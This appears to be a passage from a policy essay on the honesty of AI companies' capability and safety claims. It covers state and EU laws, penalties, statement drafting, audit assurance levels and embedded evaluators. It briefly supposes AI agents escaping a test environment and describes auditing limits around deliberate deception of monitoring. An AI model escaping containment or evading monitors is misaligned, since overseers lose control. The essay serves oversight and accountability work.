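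*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He argued that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, but that the protections might be necessary. The size of this advantage would depend on who has to comply. If the new duties applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, they would place little burden on a start-up.

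### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires a published framework and a transparency report for each new model, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It also forbids materially false or misleading reports to the state, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026). Illinois has adopted a similar approach, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring both states.

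The EU's AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can demand information from a provider and fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. This power doesn't cover a misleading post announcing a model, though EU consumer law might.

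| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties for new models since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |
| Misleading information | Public statements about catastrophic risk or the company's framework | Includes confidential reports to the state | Answers to the Commission's requests |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

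Federal law could displace the state laws. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. OpenAI has also proposed replacing state laws with a federal system. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that if Congress removed the state laws first, there could be a period when neither system worked. People misled about catastrophic risk would then have to rely on general laws against fraud and deception.

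### When a safety report contradicts a filing

Investors and regulators can compare a company's safety reports with what it tells shareholders. Suppose the maker of Larch 2 reports to California's Office of Emergency Services that agents escaped its test environment twice in May, then tells investors in June that such an escape "could" happen. The report would be evidence both that the warning was misleading and that the company knew it. Reports to the office are exempt from public records requests, so investors might not learn of the contradiction until a lawsuit or an investigation.

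A case about self-driving cars shows how courts can use such a record. In October 2023, a car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian and dragged them about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it was required to give regulators a full account. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan let key claims proceed after comparing the regulatory record with Cruise's public statements, as Pao and colleagues recount. The judge had not decided whether Cruise committed fraud.

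The judge also ruled that investors could sue over the description of the cars as having "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines that term, but not over "fully driverless", which they would have understood to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. Courts may treat "critical" and "tier 2" like "Level 4 autonomy" when companies use them to describe AI models, since a published framework defines each term.

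Pao and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, recommend that companies put all their statements about AI through a shared review and record the factual basis for each claim before making it. These steps would also make the statements more accurate. Their advice to prefer plain, non-technical language in public is less helpful to readers, because it is partly meant to make statements harder to test against a definition.

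Two documents can also differ without contradicting each other. Anthropic's share prospectus was more definite about its models' ability to help with chemical and biological weapons than its earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.7. But Anthropic had released stronger models in between, so both documents could be accurate. Anyone alleging a contradiction should first check that the documents cover the same model and the same period.

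### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A company that breaks a precise promise in its framework is easy to catch. In August 2025, before SB 53, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on one benchmark. Gallagher recounts that a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. If xAI had promised only to "take honesty seriously", nobody could have shown that it broke the promise. SB 53 makes breaking such a promise illegal, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

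Gallagher argues that this is already happening. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that was much less detailed than its existing safety policy and attached no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Anthropic kept the detailed policy as a voluntary document, then removed its commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. OpenAI also has two frameworks, and keeps the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond legal requirements.

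Precise promises can distort capability statements too. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If reaching a threshold would have stopped a model's release, staff had a strong incentive to conclude that the model fell short. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

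Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has defended the flexibility of SB 53, arguing that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best safety standards. That is a good reason not to write a test score into law, but it doesn't justify letting companies choose promises that nobody can check.

A better reply is that, under SB 53, a framework that omitted capability thresholds altogether would not comply, and a company that weakens its framework must publish its reasons. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers everything a frontier developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including claims about a voluntary policy. If Anthropic falsely claimed to be following its detailed policy, having a less detailed legal document would not protect it.

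The objection therefore applies mainly to the duty to follow one's own framework. The problem may be smaller in the EU, because companies that sign its voluntary code of practice commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which must go beyond best practice (METR, 2025). An earlier version of California's SB 53 required annual independent audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law doesn't. Gallagher points out that audits would achieve little if the promises being audited were empty, and suggests that an independent body should write the standards, as one does for American accounting.

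### What a $1 million penalty deters

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to figures from Bloomberg that Mowshowitz cites. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is a tiny fraction of that:

$1 million / $16.8 billion ≈ 0.006%.

At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Suppose a misleading safety statement let a company of this size release a model one day earlier, and the model brought in a tenth of its revenue. The extra day would bring in about $18 million in sales and, at the 11% operating margin that Mowshowitz reports, about $2 million in profit. The company would still profit after paying the maximum for one violation. The original $10 million maximum would have made the statement unprofitable if the company expected to be caught, but not if the chance of being caught was only 10%.

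The total could be larger if a judge counted several violations, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. By comparison, the EU maximum is 3% of annual revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion if revenue in all four quarters matched its third, for an annual total of $67 billion.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, and the act doesn't mention injunctions in such a suit. But the attorney general can seek an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, as in the current case against OpenAI. An order that delayed the same model by a week would cost the developer about $128 million in sales, far more than the penalty.

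Private lawsuits could cost more. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November 2026, so a 1% fall would wipe out $15 billion. If the fall came after a safety claim was exposed as false, shareholders could try to recover their losses under securities law. Customers might argue that a violation of SB 53 is also an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, though they would have to show that they lost money. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, but this use of it is untested.

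Damage to its reputation may also deter a company, especially one that sells to hospitals, banks or governments that need to trust its safeguards. This damage is harder to estimate, because customers may keep using a model they find useful even after its maker misleads them.

All of these deterrents depend on someone discovering the false statement. The Midas Project noticed OpenAI's missing tiers by comparing published documents. A false figure in a confidential summary of internal risks would probably be discovered only if an employee reported it or the state asked for the underlying test results.

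## Writing a capability statement that others can check

The makers of Larch 2 could have avoided most of the faults in their launch claim by starting work on it before the test. Once the marketing staff have a good number, few people at the company want to hear that it came from a flattering comparison.

### Before the results come in

The testing team first writes down which tasks and rival models it will use, how many attempts each model gets, how it will grade them and which figures it will publish. It gives a dated copy of this plan to someone outside the launch team. Committing to publish every result stops the company from showing only the benchmarks on which Larch 2 happened to lead. The plan should also include a check of the grading of a random sample of successes as well as failures. Otherwise the team will tend to find only the grading errors that lowered the score. For a dangerous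 ability, the team has to state in the plan which result would count as crossing the threshold.

Plans usually change, but a company can disclose what it changed. Gringras and Salahshoor registered the plan for their audit of academic papers in advance, then switched to a different model for classifying the papers and didn't enforce one of their stopping rules. They list these changes in their paper, so readers can judge how much each one matters.

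During the test, the team records the exact model version, the settings and tools, the spending limit, the number of attempts and the result on every task. It also records how many other versions it tried. Anyone with this record can work out the margin of error.

### Before and after publication

Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch then compares the draft announcement with the test record. The reviewer writes the supporting result beside each factual claim. If there is none, the team removes the claim or runs another test. The reviewer also looks for results that the draft omits but a customer or regulator would want to know.

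Executives' posts need the same check, which could have caught the change of wording in Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems.

The head of testing signs the final text to vouch for the figures, and the reviewer signs to vouch that the wording matches them. Publishing their names, as Goldacre suggested for press releases, gives both a reason to refuse a bad draft.

The published statement includes what the company didn't test, the date of the test, and what would make the result out of date, such as a new version of the model or a change to its tools. If the company later finds an error, it corrects the original post and leaves the old figure visible beside the new one. Weil deleted his post, which stopped it from spreading but didn't notify the people who had already read it.

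### An overstatement, rewritten

The original claim was "Larch 2 fixes 82% of software bugs, more than any other model." Suppose the best rival, Alder 3, fixed 312 of the same 400 bugs under the same conditions. The table shows a replacement claim, built one sentence at a time.

| New wording | What it gains |
|---|---|
| "Larch 2 fixed 82% of bugs in our test of 400 reports from public software projects." | A buyer with private code can see that the test used different material |
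| "Version 2.0.3 had one attempt at each bug, with reasoning switched on and permission to run the code." | Another team can repeat the test on the same model |
| "The margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Alder 3 fixed 78%, and the difference may be due to chance." | Readers don't choose Larch 2 because of a lead that may not exist |
| "We ran the test on June 12, 2026. We did not test private code or check whether the fixes caused new bugs." | Readers know how old the result is and what to test for themselves |

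The company gives up the most with the third change, which removes the phrase "more than any other model". But two equally good models would differ by at least 4 points on a test of this size about one time in six, so the company never had good evidence for that phrase. The most important limit, "in our test of 400 reports", belongs in the first sentence because journalists drop most caveats that come later.

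### An understatement, rewritten

The company also announced that Larch 2 "cannot break into a company's network". The model had failed in all 30 attempts on a practice network. Suppose the testers also recorded that they stopped each attempt after two hours, and that in 11 attempts the model found a flaw that could have let it in but ran out of time to use it.

Changing "cannot" to "did not, in 30 attempts" turns a claim about every network into a report of one test. Adding that the test can't rule out a success rate of nearly 10% helps readers who don't know how to calculate this themselves. The time limit and the tools tell a security team what an attacker could improve on. The 11 near misses matter most, since a hospital that had read only the original sentence would have had no reason to hurry its repairs. The new statement reads:

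"In June 2026, Larch 2 (version 2.0.3) failed to break into a practice network in 30 attempts. Its true success rate could still be nearly 10%. We used a version that does not refuse such requests, gave it standard hacking tools and stopped each attempt after two hours. In 11 attempts it found a flaw that could have let it in, but ran out of time. We have not tested longer attempts."

This text wouldn't help an attacker, because it doesn't identify the flaw or the prompts. It might worry customers, but a company that doesn't want to publish it should at least withhold the original too.

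### VERSIO-AI and audit cards

Gringras and Salahshoor have proposed a checklist called VERSIO-AI for academic papers that test language models. A company could use it too, though they didn't design it for launch posts. Its 13 items cover:

- the exact model version, how the testers got access to it, and when
- where the model ranks among its maker's models, what kind of AI the claim is about, and what the testers compared it with
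- reasoning mode and effort, tools, surrounding software and prompts
- sampling settings, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence

Three of the 13 items form a minimum, which Gringras and Salahshoor call the Core 3: the exact version, the kind of AI the claim is about, and whether reasoning was on. A paper that tests a small, cheap model fails the second if it draws conclusions about the best AI available, but passes if it claims only to describe a model in ordinary use. Reporting all three takes about two sentences. None of the 13 item titles mentions a margin of error, so a company should report that too.

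VERSIO-AI is still a proposal. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that omit the Core 3, but the checklist's detailed specification has a different rule, based on the model version and the test date. They haven't yet reconciled the two. No AI company appears to have adopted the checklist.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also ask evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. A company can add all this to a system card without writing a separate document.

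Staufer and colleagues gave 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 a score of 0 to 2 for how fully they covered each subject. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how the company chose and paid the evaluators. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that stated and justified having no outside review would get full marks for review. No company seems to have adopted audit cards by name.

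### Four levels of outside assurance

A company that says "independent experts tested our model" could mean that the experts spent two weeks with a chatbot or two years inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* to help readers judge how much to trust such a statement.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
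|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually weeks; several model versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between written policy and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, staff interviews, partial access to the model's workings | Careless testing, selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
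| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. They think some recent assessments meet AAL-1, and in January 2026 they thought the top two levels weren't yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand.

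An audit can be correct about one model and still mislead people about the company. If auditors find that the public version of Larch 2 is well controlled, the company might write "independent auditors confirmed our safeguards" while its employees use a stronger version with fewer restrictions. The statement should therefore name the model the auditors examined and give the level of assurance they reached.

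### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman offered "employee level" access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

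Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already tried a limited version of this in a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot.

Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Under METR's earlier, weaker terms, Anthropic could have blocked the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it didn't remove anything from it.

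METR published its first results under the new arrangement on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

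METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which readers would not have learned from Anthropic's own report.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. For six weeks starting in early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce's staff can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's employees use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

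*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes how Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They can publish what OpenAI's employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can report the refusal.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. OpenAI and Transluce intend to broaden access in early 2027, so OpenAI may still keep the promise. In early December 2026, though, Anthropic could support the statement "outside evaluators have employee-level access to our models" much better than OpenAI could.

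### Who should have to do the work

People who doubt a claim usually have to investigate it themselves. Kou and colleagues object to this in academic machine learning, where researchers gain money and influence by promising social benefits. Regulators, journalists and the people a system harms must then learn the technology well enough to show what it does, while the researchers need to learn very little about those groups. Kou and colleagues conclude that researchers should state such claims openly and defend them. They point to a conference on applied AI that has published work on systems in use, with measurable benefits, for more than thirty years, which suggests that the demand is realistic.

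Their argument is about researchers, but it applies more strongly to companies, which profit more directly from their claims and already hold the test records. A company can look up the number of attempts in minutes, while an outsider might spend weeks trying to reconstruct it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's stated safety claims and publish what they find, which only works if the claims are precise enough to be disproved.

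### Whether disclosure achieves anything

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways in which rules about disclosing training data fail. The required information may not serve the rule's purpose, as when a law meant to protect personal data requires only a general summary, from which people can't learn whether a company used their data. The information may be impossible to check, since questioning a model can't reveal whether the people in its training data consented. And even accurate information may not change what companies do or what the public understands.

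A bank can't tell from a capability statement how well a model will do on the bank's own code, even if the statement fully describes how Larch 2 did on 400 public bug reports. But the bank can use that description to run a similar test on its own bugs.

Claims about capabilities are easier to check than claims about training data, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. Outsiders still can't see how many versions the company tried or whether it wrote its test plan before testing, so checking those details requires an auditor or an employee willing to speak up.

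Most customers will never read the details, but they can benefit if a few people do. The Midas Project noticed from published documents alone that risk tiers were missing from OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI may not change anything as a result, and more disclosure alone won't force it to.

### Auditors, secrets and lawyers

An auditor that depends on a company for money or access has a reason to soften its criticism. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which removes the financial reason, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and will decide whether to invite it back. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

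METR's record with Anthropic is somewhat reassuring. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports generally clear. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of another report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed survey. Anthropic still gave METR more access that autumn. Other companies might not respond to criticism this way, so Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. AAL-3 would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

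Companies also argue that details can help attackers or competitors, which is sometimes a good reason to redact them. When a redaction removes important evidence, the auditor should be free to say so, as METR was. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is right that giving evaluators access isn't enough, and the public can learn little from evaluators who have full access but can explain almost none of what they find.

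The hardest objection to answer is that lawyers will rewrite candid statements until they are useless. The growth of general language about AI in companies' filings suggests this is a real danger. For claims about what a product can do, though, a good lawyer should prefer the new Larch 2 statement. "Fixed 328 of 400 bugs in our test" is much easier to defend than "fixes 82% of software bugs", because the company promises less.

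Publishing the 11 near misses, by contrast, gives plaintiffs evidence that the company knew of a danger, so a lawyer has good reason to cut the sentence that reports them. The reviewer can record such cuts and refuse to sign if what remains is misleading, but a chief executive can overrule the reviewer. A legal duty to report near misses would make omitting them risky too, and protection for companies that report early would make including them less risky.

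### What one company can do alone

A company can follow the whole drafting procedure without anyone's permission, and it can invite auditors and promise not to censor their conclusions. But if Larch 2's makers publish a margin of error while a rival simply claims to be the best, some customers will choose the rival.

A shared standard would reduce this disadvantage and make statements easier to compare. Companies would have to agree, for example, on whether a model that tries five times and submits its best answer has had one attempt or five. Evaluators have started to standardise their own reporting. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to describe its working conditions at OpenAI.

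Only a government can compel a reluctant company to open its records or punish it for lying to auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body, with government-approved standards, to oversee auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. That would take time to set up. Meanwhile, before signing a contract, government buyers could require vendors to report the model version, number of attempts and margin of error. This would also help the agencies that received AI FactSheets with no performance figures.
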